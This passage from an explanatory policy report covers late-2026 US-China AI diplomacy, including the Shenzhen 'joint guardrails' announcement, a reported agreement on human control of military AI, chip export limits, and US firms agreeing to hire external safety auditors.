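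Exchanging test methods is a form of technology sharing, but neither side has publicly promised restraint in return. The incident channel is the closest thing to monitoring in the announced terms. Reliable accident reports would help a sharing bargain, since an accident can expose secret research, but a government running a secret programme would be the least likely to report its accidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against the risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that the two had agreed to establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that there were no details on what the guardrails would be, when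 the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to TechRadar, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Verifying the agreement would be difficult even with detailed terms. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons after five years of work.

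American policy on chips has moved away from sharing. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. After the trip, Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none. A leading country could offer to lift such controls as part of a bargain, but neither government has announced such an offer.

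On 3 December, US officials met six firms that had signed a domestic AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The announced terms give China no access to the auditors' findings. If auditors learned to check unreleased models without exposing company secrets, however, a later agreement between the two countries could draw on their experience.
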